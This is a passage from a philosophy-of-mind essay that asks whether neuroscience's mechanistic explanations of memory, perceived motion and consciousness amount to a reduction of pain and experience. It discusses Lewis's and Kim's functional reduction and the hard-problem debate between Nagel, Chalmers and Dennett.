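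Carl Gillett's *Reduction and Emergence in Science and Philosophy* (2016) is more useful for the question about pain, because Gillett asks what sort of relation these explanations describe. He answers that it is composition: the opening and closing of channels, together with the movement of the ions, makes up the impulse while it is happening, rather than coming first and producing it afterwards. Gillett thinks that scientists' explanations by composition give reductionists their best argument. Once we can account for everything a whole does by what its parts do, simplicity seems to favour believing only in the parts. On Gillett's account, scientific emergentists reply that parts may behave differently inside certain wholes, so we cannot account for everything by studying the parts in simpler surroundings.

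The second premise of the disputed inference from scientific to philosophical reduction is that whatever a brain process explains is nothing over and above that process. This is much more plausible if "explains" means "explains by composition". But then the first premise has to be true in the same sense. Neuroscientists would have to show that brain processes make up the felt character of an experience, not merely that they cause or accompany it.

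### Memory, from a protein to a group of cells

Memory is the case that reductionists cite most often. In the standard account, a lasting memory depends on lasting changes in the synapses, the junctions between neurons. The main steps are these:

1. An active neuron releases glutamate onto a neighbour. If the neighbour is active as well, certain receptors let calcium into it.
2. The calcium sets off changes in proteins already at the synapse, which strengthen the connection for an hour or so.
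3. With strong or repeated stimulation, the cell also produces more cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule, which activates an enzyme that can reach the nucleus.
4. The enzyme activates CREB, a protein that switches on certain genes.
5. The cell uses those genes to make new proteins, and these keep the synapse strong.

If this is right, an animal with too little CREB should learn normally and then forget. Bourtchuladze and colleagues tested this in *Deficient long-term memory in mice with a targeted mutation of the cAMP-responsive element-binding protein* (1994), using mice whose mutation removed two of the main forms of CREB. They gave the mice a foot shock in a chamber, later put them back, and measured how long they froze in fear. The mutants remembered as well as normal mice half an hour after training, but froze much less a day later. They also had trouble remembering the position of a platform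 hidden underwater in a pool. In slices of hippocampus from the mutants, the strengthening of synapses that normally lasts for hours had disappeared after 90 minutes.

The match between the slices and the behaviour is impressive, but CREB is only part of the explanation. Kogan and colleagues reported in 1997 that the same kind of mutant forms normal long-term memories if the training sessions are spaced further apart. The philosopher Jacqueline Sullivan reviewed the history of the pool test and found no clear consensus among scientists, including its inventor, about what it measures.

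Later experiments targeted the cells that carry a particular memory, rather than the protein CREB itself. In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Han and colleagues studied the amygdala, a region involved in fear, where neurons with extra CREB are more likely to become part of a new memory. They raised CREB in some of these neurons, trained the mice, and then killed those neurons. The mice stopped showing the learned fear, but killing a similar number of neurons at random did not have this effect.

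In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues engineered mice so that hippocampal neurons active during a shock would start making a channel that opens in blue light. They then put the mice in a different chamber, where the animals had no reason to be afraid, and alternated three-minute periods with and without light. The mice froze more when the light was on. Mice that had never been shocked did not freeze more in the light, even with a similar proportion of light-sensitive cells. Neither did mice that had been shocked in one chamber but whose light-sensitive cells were those active in another, harmless one. The effect therefore depended on reactivating the cells that had been active during the shock.

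These experiments meet both parts of Craver's test. Fear training engages the cells, and killing or stimulating them changes what the animal does. Researchers have not confirmed the mechanism of any other mental capacity so directly, from genes to behaviour.

Neuroscientists are still revising their account of the mechanism. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (2015), Ryan and colleagues trained mice with a shock, then immediately gave them a drug that blocks the making of new proteins. The mice later behaved as if they had forgotten the shock, and the relevant cells lacked the strengthened synapses that normally follow learning. Yet when the researchers activated those cells with light, the mice froze. Apparently the memory had survived in the pattern of connections, but the mice could not retrieve it on their own. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the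 mouse hippocampus* (2025), Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscope images to reconstruct hippocampal neurons that had been active during learning. These neurons showed no strong preference for connecting with one another, contrary to the slogan that cells that fire together wire together. They had expanded their connections through unusual contacts in which one nerve ending serves several receiving sites.

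### Bickle's molecular reductionism

In *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003), John Bickle, a philosopher who once defended the New Wave model of theory reduction, argues that molecular neuroscientists reduce a psychological phenomenon when they intervene on a molecule or a cell, find systematic effects on behaviour, and trace the steps in between. They don't also need to derive laws or bridge laws. Bickle thinks psychology is useful for finding out what to look for, but that the psychological explanation explains nothing further once the molecular one is complete.

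This seems an accurate description of what many laboratories do. Most members of the Society for Neuroscience work on cells and molecules, although philosophers have tended to study theories of whole networks and systems. Bickle also knows the science first-hand, having written a book with Alcino Silva, the senior researcher on the CREB experiment, about how to plan such studies.

The claim that the molecular explanation replaces the others is less convincing. In the 2015 experiment, the researchers could make sense of the amnesia only by distinguishing storing a memory from retrieving it, a psychological distinction they would have missed if they had tracked only freezing. They also had to know which cells connect with which, and a list of molecules doesn't include that information. Craver's account, which includes explanations at several levels, fits the experiment better than Bickle's.

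According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics complain that Bickle's account departs so far from traditional accounts of reduction that it no longer addresses the questions that motivated them. One of those questions was whether the mind is anything more than the brain. Intervening on CREB and watching a mouse freeze can't settle this, because a property dualist would predict the same freezing.

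Researchers have gone a long way towards an explanation by composition of one capacity, the ability of a past event to change what an animal does later. Few dualists would object to saying that this capacity is nothing over and above the changes in the cells. A person who remembers a burn may also relive it, with some of the old dread, and perhaps the mice relive the shock. But the evidence consists of freezing and swimming, and the explanation would be equally good if remembering felt like nothing to a mouse.

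### Perceived motion

The work on motion bears more directly on experience, because it studies how things look, or at least how an animal judges them to look. Area MT of the monkey visual cortex contains neurons that each respond best to motion in a particular direction. Those with the same preferred direction sit close together, so a weak current through a fine electrode mostly excites cells that share a preference, such as for upward motion.

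Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome used this arrangement in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990). Rhesus monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots, some moving together in one direction and the rest jumping about at random. The monkey then looked towards one of two lights to indicate the direction, and got a reward for a correct answer. The experimenters made the task harder by reducing the share of dots that moved together. On a random half of the trials, they stimulated a cluster of MT neurons while the dots were on the screen.

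In 1992, Salzman and colleagues published a fuller report covering 139 experiments. Stimulation had a statistically significant effect in 89 of them. In 86 of those, the monkeys more often chose the direction of motion to which the stimulated neurons responded most strongly. The current had much the same effect as making more of the dots move that way.

Bickle takes these results to show that the experimenters induced an experience of motion. If so, neuroscientists can already produce a specific felt quality by stimulating specific cells. However, the experimenters measured only the monkey's choices, so the current may have changed its judgement about the dots, as a hunch might, without changing how they looked.

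Human patients show that the objection is serious. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess about objects there, they do far better than chance. People can therefore choose accurately without any experience that they can report. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found something similar in monkeys with comparable damage, in *Blindsight in monkeys* (1995). The animals could locate a light in the affected half of the visual field, but when they could also signal that there was no light, they usually did so. Salzman's monkeys had only two options, such as up or down, and could not indicate that nothing looked different.

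The best way to meet the objection is to stimulate people's brains and ask them what they see. Rauschecker and colleagues did this in *Illusions of visual motion elicited by electrical stimulation of human MT complex* (2011), with three patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients reported movement that was not there when the human counterpart of MT was stimulated, but not when neighbouring areas were. Bickle is therefore probably right that the monkeys saw the dots differently, but this conclusion is an inference from human reports. The monkey experiments alone support only a claim about the monkeys' judgements.

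If Bickle is right about the experience as well, we can learn something about its character from the experiments. The direction a person seems to see depends on which cells are active, so an experimenter can predict the illusion by finding out which direction of motion the cells respond to most strongly. This explains why the motion looks upward rather than downward, given that it looks like anything at all. It doesn't explain why the activity of these cells comes with an experience. Nor does it show that the activity makes up the experience, since the reports would be the same if the current caused, by a law of nature, a nonphysical experience of upward motion.

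### Neural correlates and two theories of consciousness

Other neuroscientists study consciousness directly. For many years they concentrated on finding its neural correlates, the brain activity that regularly accompanies an experience. These are usually defined more strictly as the minimal neural mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for a specific experience (Albantakis, 2025, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*). "Sufficient" here means only that the experience reliably occurs when the mechanisms are active. Albantakis argues that a list of human correlates can't tell us much about creatures with different brains and doesn't give a principled account of what consciousness is in physical terms. Researchers have therefore turned to theories, and a 2022 review counted 22 in neurobiology alone.

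Two of the most influential theories of consciousness differ about what it is and where in the brain it arises. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many systems can use it. The broadcast begins with a sudden surge of activity called ignition, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a central role. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to affect itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts could not. Its proponents think the relevant network is mostly at the back of the cortex.

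Supporters of each theory had collected evidence for it largely on their own. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports a joint experiment that supporters of both theories agreed on with a group of neutral researchers. Both sides committed in advance to what their theory predicted and what would count against it. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

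| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the brain carries information about what a person sees** | At the back of the cortex; prefrontal activity adds nothing further | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| **How long the activity lasts** | For as long as the person sees the picture | A burst 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears and another after it vanishes, with near silence in between |
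| **Which areas synchronize** | Early and later visual areas, throughout the experience | Later visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

The study had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded from 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot two particular items, such as one face and one object. When the targets were a face and an object, the letters were visible but irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could look for brain activity that accompanied seeing rather than doing the task.

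### What the 2025 test found

Both theories did fairly well on the first prediction when it concerned what kind of thing a person was looking at. A computer program could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% of the time using prefrontal electrodes, where guessing would give 50%. People also see which way a face is turned, and the program could detect this from the electrodes at the back but not from the prefrontal ones. In the magnetic recordings, the program identified the direction 35% of the time from the prefrontal cortex, against 33% for guessing, and even that small signal may have leaked from elsewhere. Prefrontal activity carried no information about which particular face or object the person saw. Adding the prefrontal data never made the program more accurate. Integrated information theory implies this result,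 but workspace theorists can accept it too, because they think the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding to it.

The workspace theory did badly on timing. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method was probably not at fault, since the same analysis found such pairs at ten electrodes in visual areas. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with a double response, but it came at 0.15 seconds, which was too early. When a picture disappears, what a person sees obviously changes, so the workspace should have registered it.

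Integrated information theory narrowly passed the agreed test on timing. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Of the 53 that responded selectively to faces, eight did. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, even while the face was still in view.

The measure of synchronization that both sides had accepted supported neither theory. Integrated information theory required sustained, high-frequency synchrony among the visual areas, but the synchrony observed was brief and at low frequencies. A second measure, which the researchers had not planned to rely on, showed the brief link between visual and prefrontal areas that workspace theorists expected.

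The neutral researchers declined to name a winner. They considered the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory and the missing second burst the greatest challenge to the workspace theory. They noted that they had tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, not its mathematical or computational core. A theorist could keep that core and assign it to another part of the brain.

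### The replies

Proponents of integrated information theory replied that two of their three predictions had succeeded and that the data could not settle the third. Only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so sustained synchrony may have gone undetected. They also said they may have predicted it at the wrong frequency. The shortage of electrodes is a fair objection, which the neutral researchers acknowledged. But the theory's supporters had agreed to the design beforehand, and such agreements are meant to discourage rescuing a theory by changing details such as the frequency afterwards.

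On the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* emphasizes the successful results, namely an ignition after each picture appeared, regardless of its duration or relevance to the task. Its main objection is that everyone saw every picture clearly. The workspace theory is mainly about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, which an experiment can't test without unseen pictures. Dehaene (2026) still presents ignition as a key prediction in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, a lecture at the Collège de France.

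That objection is sound within limits, and it applies to more than the workspace theory. Without unseen pictures for comparison, we can't be sure that activity carrying information about a face has anything to do with experiencing the face, because the brain also processes faces that people don't notice. Ferrante and colleagues anticipated this. They replied that they aimed to challenge the theories, not to discover neural correlates, and that a mechanism necessary for consciousness should at least show up when people are plainly conscious of something. This answers the workspace theorists on the missing second burst, since they had predicted one for pictures that everyone could see.

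A later assessment, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, agrees that neither central prediction survived intact, but finds the more important lesson in the measurements rather than the theories. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe planned experiments on monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Experimenters can record from single neurons much more freely in animals than in people, but they will again have to infer what an animal experiences from its behavior.

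### From a correlation to an explanation

The 2025 study found correlations between what people were looking at and their brain activity. This supplied half of Craver's test for a component. The researchers engaged the whole by showing people pictures and observed the parts, but they did not change a part to see whether the experience changed. Integrated information theorists predict that people would still see faces if someone selectively silenced the prefrontal cortex, though they might lose some abstract aspects of the experience.

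Even if one theory had passed every test, it might not have explained how experiences feel. Albantakis, who works on integrated information theory, describes it as an attempt to explain the subjective quality of experience, and the workspace theory as concerned with function and behaviour. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, think this difference in aims is partly why direct comparisons have run into difficulty. A fully confirmed workspace theory would explain how the sight of a face becomes available for speech, memory and planning. This availability is a capacity, like the ability to remember a shock, though some philosophers hold that an experience consists only of such capacities. Integrated information theorists aim to explain the felt character itself, but the 2025 experiment tested their predictions about the location, duration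 and synchrony of brain activity. Those predictions could all be true even if the theory is wrong about why experiences feel as they do.

David Chalmers, a property dualist, co-authored the study. Helping to test theories of this kind is consistent with his view, because anyone who expects laws of nature to connect brain activity with experience has a reason to find out which activity is involved.

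## Functional reduction and when an explanation would be enough

A property dualist can accept any number of bridge laws and neural mechanisms and still hold that experience is something extra. Functional reduction would rule this out. We define a mental state by what it does, then find the brain mechanism that does it. If the definition is complete, nothing about the state is left to explain. This approach works well for genes and fairly well for memory. Whether it works for pain depends on whether pain can be defined entirely by what it does.

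### Lewis's argument

David Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, begins with the combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that setting the right combination produces, and in which the lock opens when you pull gently. You can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. The lock contains a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, and when they are in line, the lock opens at a pull. So in these locks, being unlocked is having the slots in line, not a second state connected to the alignment by a law of nature.

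Lewis thought that words for experiences work like "unlocked". The argument takes three lines in Lewis (1972), *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*. Applied to pain, they are:

1. Pain is the state that plays the pain role (by definition).
2. Neural state N plays the pain role (by physiology).
3. So pain is neural state N.

The pain role is the pattern of pain's typical causes and effects. Injury causes pain, and pain makes people wince, complain and want it to stop. Because the definition mentions only typical causes and effects, it allows for a paralysed patient who can't show pain and an actor who pretends to feel it. Behaviourists, who tried to define pain by behaviour alone, had trouble accounting for both cases.

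Smart had recommended the identity theory because it was simpler than dualism. In Lewis's argument the identity follows from the premises, so he doesn't need to appeal to simplicity. He compares the inference to one made by guests in a country house. A detective tells them that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body and describes what each of them did. Y, for example, set a bomb in the attic, and X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests know nothing about X, Y and Z except their parts in the plot. Once they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard played those parts, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

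The detective's story also shows how to avoid circular definitions. Pain causes distress and a desire for relief, which are mental states too, so a definition of pain that mentions them seems to assume what it should explain. But the story identifies X and Z partly by their dealings with each other, and it still picks out all three people at once. Lewis proposes to do the same with everyday psychology. We collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how stimuli, mental states and movements affect one another, and define all the mental terms together as names for whatever states fit the platitudes. The definitions still work if a few platitudes are wrong, as long as one set of states fits much better than any other.

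Physiologists have not yet shown that a neural state plays the pain role. Lewis relies instead on a more general hypothesis, that physical science can in principle explain every physical event that has an explanation. A wince is a physical event, so we never need a nonphysical state to explain it. Nonphysical states may exist, but only ones with no physical effects, and a state that can't make anyone wince isn't pain by Lewis's definition. Pain must therefore be a physical state, and neural states are the only plausible candidates.

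This reasoning makes epiphenomenalism self-contradictory, as Lewis acknowledges. Believing that pain has no effects would be like believing in married bachelors. Yet epiphenomenalists, who may well be wrong about pain, do not seem to have misunderstood the word, so the definition of pain is the part of the argument that most needs defending.

### Kim's three steps

Jaegwon Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, turned Lewis's idea into a general model of reduction:

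1. Define the property by the causal job it does.
2. Find the realizers, the physical states that do this job.
3. Explain how the realizers do it.

Kim's example is the gene. The first step is to define a gene as whatever encodes and passes on hereditary information. In the second step, biologists discover that DNA does this, at least in organisms on Earth. In the third, molecular biologists explain how DNA does it. DNA has two strands made of four kinds of base, and each kind pairs with only one other. When the strands separate, each serves as a template for a new strand, so the cell ends up with two copies. The cell also uses the order of the bases to build proteins, with each group of three bases specifying one building block. A protein may then help to make, for example, the pigment of a petal.

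Biologists made the match in the second step by looking for molecules with the effects that classical geneticists had attributed to genes. As Esfeld and colleagues report, Ausonio Marras and others have objected that this brings back bridge laws.

Memory storage is a less tidy case. Kim describes memory as a causal process in which experiences leave information in physical storage for later retrieval. We could define storing a memory of an event as being in a lasting state that the event caused and that, given a suitable reminder, leads to behaviour appropriate to the event. In mice that have learned to fear a chamber where they were shocked, the realizer seems to be a change in a group of cells that were active during the shock, and in the connections between those cells and others. Researchers would complete the third step by explaining how the sight and smell of the chamber reactivate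 these cells and how the cells' activity makes the mouse freeze. They can already explain much of this, but they still disagree about which physical change preserves the information.

In a 2015 experiment by Ryan and colleagues, mice that seemed to have forgotten a shock froze when light activated the right cells. These mice had lost the memory if a stored memory must respond to ordinary reminders, but they had kept it if activation by light is enough. The researchers separated storage from retrieval because this made better sense of their results, not because the word "memory" required it. Scientists may therefore have to return to the first step, which Kim allows for when he says that we may have to redefine a property before we can reduce it.

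### The same steps for pain

For pain, Kim uses a deliberately simple definition and the usual fiction about C-fibres. Applied to the burned cook, Kim's derivation is:

1. The cook's C-fibres are firing.
2. In humans, tissue damage makes C-fibres fire, and their firing causes winces and groans.
3. To be in pain is, by definition, to be in a state that tissue damage causes and that causes winces and groans.
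4. So the cook is in pain.

The conclusion is about pain, but lines 1 and 2 mention only the body. Line 3 mentions pain, but it only defines the word and adds no fact about the cook. In a derivation of the kind Ernest Nagel described, line 3 would be a bridge law, which a dualist could regard as an extra law of nature. Kim points out that a definition isn't an extra premise of this kind. Anyone who accepts the definition and the physiology must accept that the cook is in pain, and that nothing more was needed for the pain to occur.

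The derivation would also explain why pain occurs with this neural state and not another. William James wrote in 1890 that we could only list such correlations, with "no glimmer of explanation". If Kim's definition is right, pain occurs with C-fibre firing in humans because C-fibre firing plays the causal role that defines pain.

A successful functional reduction would therefore be both a scientific and a philosophical reduction. If an explanation follows Kim's three steps, and the definition captures everything about the mental state, then the state is nothing over and above the brain process that explains it. The disputed premise is that this is true of everything a brain process explains.

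### Is pain the role or the realizer?

Philosophers who define pain by its role still disagree about what pain is. On the realizer view, pain is the state that plays the role, which in humans might be neural state N. On the role view, pain is the property of having some state that plays the role. Philosophers call such a property second-order, because to have it is to have another property that meets a certain condition. *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) describes the role view as "hard-core functionalism".

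The two views describe a human and an octopus in pain differently. On the role view, pain is a property that the human and the octopus share, even though their nervous systems have little in common. On the realizer view, pain in humans is one state and pain in octopuses is another, and we use one word for both because they play the same role.

Lewis identifies an experience with the realizer, the state that plays the experience's role. But he admits that when we say "the cook is in pain", we ascribe a different attribute to the cook, that of being in whatever state plays the role. In Lewis's example, blue is the colour of his socks, but saying that a thing is the colour of his socks is not saying that it is blue. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says he does not know whether he is a functionalist, perhaps because "functionalism" can mean so many things.

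Both views would leave nothing about pain unexplained if the definition of pain were complete. On the role view, pain isn't identical to neural state N, but a cook in state N needs nothing further to be in pain. However, the role view has more trouble explaining how pain causes anything. If N makes the cook wince, it is unclear what causal contribution is left for the property of having some state that makes people wince. Kim tries to avoid this problem by arguing that each particular pain is identical to the particular occurrence of its realizer, and so has all of that realizer's causal powers.

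### Why the third step needs parts

Kim said little about the third step. Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, argues that we can carry it out only by describing how the parts of the realizer work. If we define water partly by the fact that it expands when it freezes, and then discover that H2O does this, we still don't know why it does. The explanation is that in liquid water, heat keeps breaking the bonds between molecules, so the structure partly collapses. In ice, the bonds hold the molecules in a more open arrangement, which takes up more room.

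According to Endicott, a physicalist can't leave this step out. The first two steps could be completed even if it were a brute fact that H2O expands on freezing, or that DNA transmits hereditary information. If nothing more basic explained facts like these, physicalism would be in trouble even without the problem of experience.

Repeating the first two steps at a lower level doesn't help. Suppose someone asks how a machine moves its robotic arms and is told that a second machine inside it moves them, and that inside the second is a third. However many machines we add, we won't learn how the arms move until somebody describes springs, motors or signals.

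Endicott calls the resulting picture less reductive. An ion channel doesn't have the same causes and effects as the brain region that contains it, so we can't identify its properties with those of the region. Instead, we explain the whole by its parts, much like in the mechanistic explanations that Craver describes.

Neuroscientists have already done much of this third step for pain. They can explain, for example, why the cook's hand jerks back, and nothing suggests that they will be unable to explain the rest of the pain role. If pain cannot be reduced as genes were, the problem will be in how pain is defined.

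### What a definition might leave out

Thomas Nagel makes this objection in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). A reduction has to start from an analysis of the thing we want to reduce. If the analysis omits something, the reduction will omit it too, however good the science is. Nagel accepts that experiences cause behaviour and that we can describe them by their functions. But he thinks these descriptions can't be the whole analysis, because they could also be true of robots that behaved like people and experienced nothing.

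Nagel uses the bat to illustrate what reductive accounts of the mind omit. Most bats find their way by sonar. They emit high-pitched shrieks, and their brains compare each shriek with its echoes to work out the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things around them. Scientists can study all of this. But Nagel argues that imagining ourselves with webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down in an attic all day tells us only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

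For Nagel, facts about experience are subjective in the sense that only creatures of a similar type can fully grasp them. He isn't claiming that experiences are private to each individual, since people are similar enough that they can often take up another person's point of view and understand what that person feels. By contrast, a Martian without eyesight could fully understand lightning as a physical phenomenon, because the way lightning looks to us is no part of lightning. Nagel doubts that the Martian could understand our experience of seeing lightning that way, since a description that leaves out our point of view seems to leave out the experience.

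The bat example is stronger than the robot example, which assumes that something could function just as we do and feel nothing. A functionalist will deny that. It is very plausible that we could have a complete account of bat sonar and still not know what using it is like. But this is a limit on what we can understand, and it doesn't follow that the bat's experience isn't a physical process. Nagel agrees, and concludes only that we don't yet have any idea how physicalism could be true. The bat is still awkward for Lewis, because if an experience is by definition whatever plays a certain role, we might expect someone who knows everything about the role to know what the experience is like.

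### Easy problems and the hard problem

Chalmers develops the objection in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* by dividing the problems of consciousness into two groups. The easy problems are to explain how a system:

- distinguishes stimuli and reacts to them
- brings information together
- reports its mental states and gains access to them
- focuses its attention
- controls its behaviour
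- differs when awake from when asleep.

Chalmers calls problems such as explaining learning and memory "easy" because each is about how a system performs a function, so we can solve it by specifying a mechanism. He still expects the details to take a century or two. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with any experience.

Chalmers tests the distinction on a hypothesis that Francis Crick and Christof Koch published in 1990. The brain processes an object's colour and shape along separate pathways, but it must combine them for us to see a red cup as one thing. Neuroscientists call this combining "binding". Crick and Koch proposed that neurons representing features of the same object fire in step, in oscillations of 35 to 75 cycles per second, and that these oscillations are the basis of consciousness.

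If the hypothesis is right about binding, we can carry out all three of Kim's steps. We define binding as bringing together separate pieces of information about one thing for later use, identify synchronized firing as what does this, and explain how it does so. Nobody could reasonably complain that this explained the synchrony but not the binding. Yet we still wouldn't know why a person experiences the bound information, especially since the brain may also bind information that never becomes conscious. Chalmers adds that if we did know why binding gives rise to experience, the details of the oscillations would hardly matter.

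Koch had said much the same, so this isn't really a criticism of Crick and Koch. In a 1992 interview that Chalmers quotes, Koch suggested setting aside subjective feelings, which might have no scientific solution, and studying visual awareness first. He used "visual awareness" to mean the ability to identify a cup of coffee and reach for it.

Chalmers thinks that, for any function neuroscientists explain, we can ask without conceptual error why experience accompanies it. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he supports this with zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without experience. If he is right, experience has no functional definition, so Kim's first step is impossible.

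### The functionalist reply

Daniel Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, thinks Chalmers has repeated the vitalists' error. He imagines a vitalist who grants that biologists will explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems of life. The hard problem, this vitalist says, is why all these processes are accompanied by life. We would reply that being alive is nothing more than such processes. Dennett asks why we shouldn't give Chalmers the same reply about consciousness.

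Chalmers had anticipated the comparison with vitalism. Vitalists doubted that any physical mechanism could do what living things do, and they gave up that doubt once biologists found the mechanisms. But people who are puzzled by experience may remain so even though they already grant that the brain can perform every function.

Dennett replies that the functions are what puzzle them, whether they realize it or not. As evidence, he lists what impresses him about his own consciousness, including delight and dismay, sinking feelings of foreboding, the inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once, and being moved to tears by a vivid memory of someone's death. He thinks all of these are functions, or dispositions to perform them. If we subtract them, he argues, all that remains is some people's conviction that there is a further, indescribable quality, which by hypothesis can't move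 us, annoy us or remind us of anything.

The pain of the burn draws the cook's attention, interrupts any plans, makes the cook seek relief and leaves a lasting wariness of stoves. The more of these effects we list, the less obvious it is that the sting is something separate from them. Dennett seems right that people underestimate how much of an experience consists of its effects. But some entries on Dennett's own list, such as sinking feelings, are names of experiences. Listing a sinking feeling as a function doesn't show that it is only a set of dispositions, which is the point in dispute.

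Chalmers answered Dennett's commentary and 25 others in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*. In a passage quoted in the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Chalmers' theory of consciousness* (2019), he objects that Dennett is relying on introspection when he looks within and reports finding only functions. In another quoted passage, he concedes that Dennett could bring a similar charge against him, because Chalmers's own arguments take for granted the existence of consciousness, in a sense that already distinguishes it from any function.

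That concession seems correct, so neither can convince the other without a further argument. Vitalism shows that a question can still seem open when it isn't. This gives us some reason to distrust our sense that there is a hard problem, but it can't show that this sense is mistaken.

Critics often say that a functional account may explain what pain is while ignoring how pain feels. Lewis gives a different reply in Lewis (1983), *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, and on the last page of the paper it follows. He argues that this mistake is impossible because pain is a feeling, and to have a pain is to feel it, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how the state feels. In the same way, nobody can work out whether a number is composite while ignoring what factors it has.

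Lewis is right that we can't settle whether a state is pain separately from how it feels. It would therefore be inconsistent to accept his functional account of pain and then complain that it omits the feeling. But a critic can reply that if the pain role doesn't settle how a state feels, it doesn't settle whether the state is pain either, so Lewis's definition is wrong.

### Kim's verdict

Kim, who did much to develop functional reduction, concluded that it works for only part of the mind. He thought that beliefs, desires and other kinds of thought are probably reducible. According to Melnyk's review of Kim's book *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, Kim's main reason is that it would be incoherent to deny that a creature has beliefs if it functioned and behaved exactly as we do.

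Melnyk thinks Kim reaches this conclusion too quickly, and mentions possible counterexamples that Kim doesn't discuss. One is Ned Block's imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, which converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list, but seems not to think at all. Blockhead is a better objection to defining thought by outward behaviour than to defining it by function, because looking up replies is nothing like the way our beliefs and desires interact.

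Kim treats experiences differently. He relies on the possibility that two people's colour experiences could play the same roles but feel different. Both people might call tomatoes red and lettuce green, and sort them equally well, although tomatoes look to one of them the way lettuce looks to the other. This is a more modest possibility than zombies, which Melnyk says Kim rejects as incoherent. If it is possible, we can't define an experience of red by its role. We can make the same argument about bodily sensations by imagining that an itch plays the role of pain.

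A note to Kim's textbook chapter *Consciousness and the Mind-Body Problem* suggests that such a reversal may not have to be possible. The issue is whether we can define words for experiences in functional terms, and we can't if the reversal is coherently conceivable.

Melnyk accepts that this might show something about our concepts, but questions why a functional definition must come from analysing them. Scientists might discover that pain is a functional property, and no thought experiment about itches could refute them. Research on memory supports Melnyk, since laboratory results helped scientists determine what storing a memory is. But a definition that we have to discover is no longer free in Kim's sense. It would be a claim about the world, like a bridge law, and a dualist could ask for evidence that pain *is* the functional property and doesn't merely accompany it.

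Kim thinks we can reduce the similarities and differences among a person's experiences, because they have a causal role, but not the intrinsic feel of each experience, such as the way red looks. The two people in the example both see that tomatoes differ in colour from lettuce, and they sort them accordingly.

Kim thinks this intrinsic feel can't cause anything either. The cook's wince already has a sufficient physical cause in the brain, which leaves no causal role for a separate, nonphysical feeling. Melnyk rejects the principle behind this argument, that an event can't have two sufficient causes at once except by a kind of coincidence. Drinking five whiskies is enough to make someone tipsy, and so is drinking the alcohol they contain. Both are causes, although whisky isn't pure alcohol. This is a good reply for physicalists who think brain states realize pain without being identical to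 it. It helps dualists less, because they deny that pain and the brain state are as closely related as the whisky and its alcohol.

Kim was untroubled by this result. Earley's *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry* quotes him on the intrinsic feels: "they make no causal difference and we won't miss them". This is odd, because the opening chapter of Kim's book describes the felt qualities of experience as "perhaps the only things that ultimately matter to us". If Kim is right, how the burn feels plays no part in making the cook reach for the cold tap.

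Kim called the resulting position "physicalism, or something near enough". The textbook chapter says, more cautiously, that Kim has found the arguments for identifying experiences with brain states unpersuasive but has not shown that the identification is impossible. If the identification worked, physicalists could reduce thoughts by their functions and feelings by identity, which would cover the whole mind.

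## Why the reduction of heat may be no precedent for pain

Kim concluded that we can't reduce the intrinsic feel of an experience by defining its function. Physicalists can still claim that a pain is a brain process, and they often support this with cases from the history of physics. Physicists discovered that heat is the motion of molecules, light is electromagnetic waves and sound is compression waves in the air. These discoveries surprised people, but nobody now thinks heat is something extra that accompanies the motion. Perhaps pain will turn out the same way. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), identity theorists held that identifying pain with C-fibre stimulation is conceptually no more problematic than identifying lightning with an electrical discharge.

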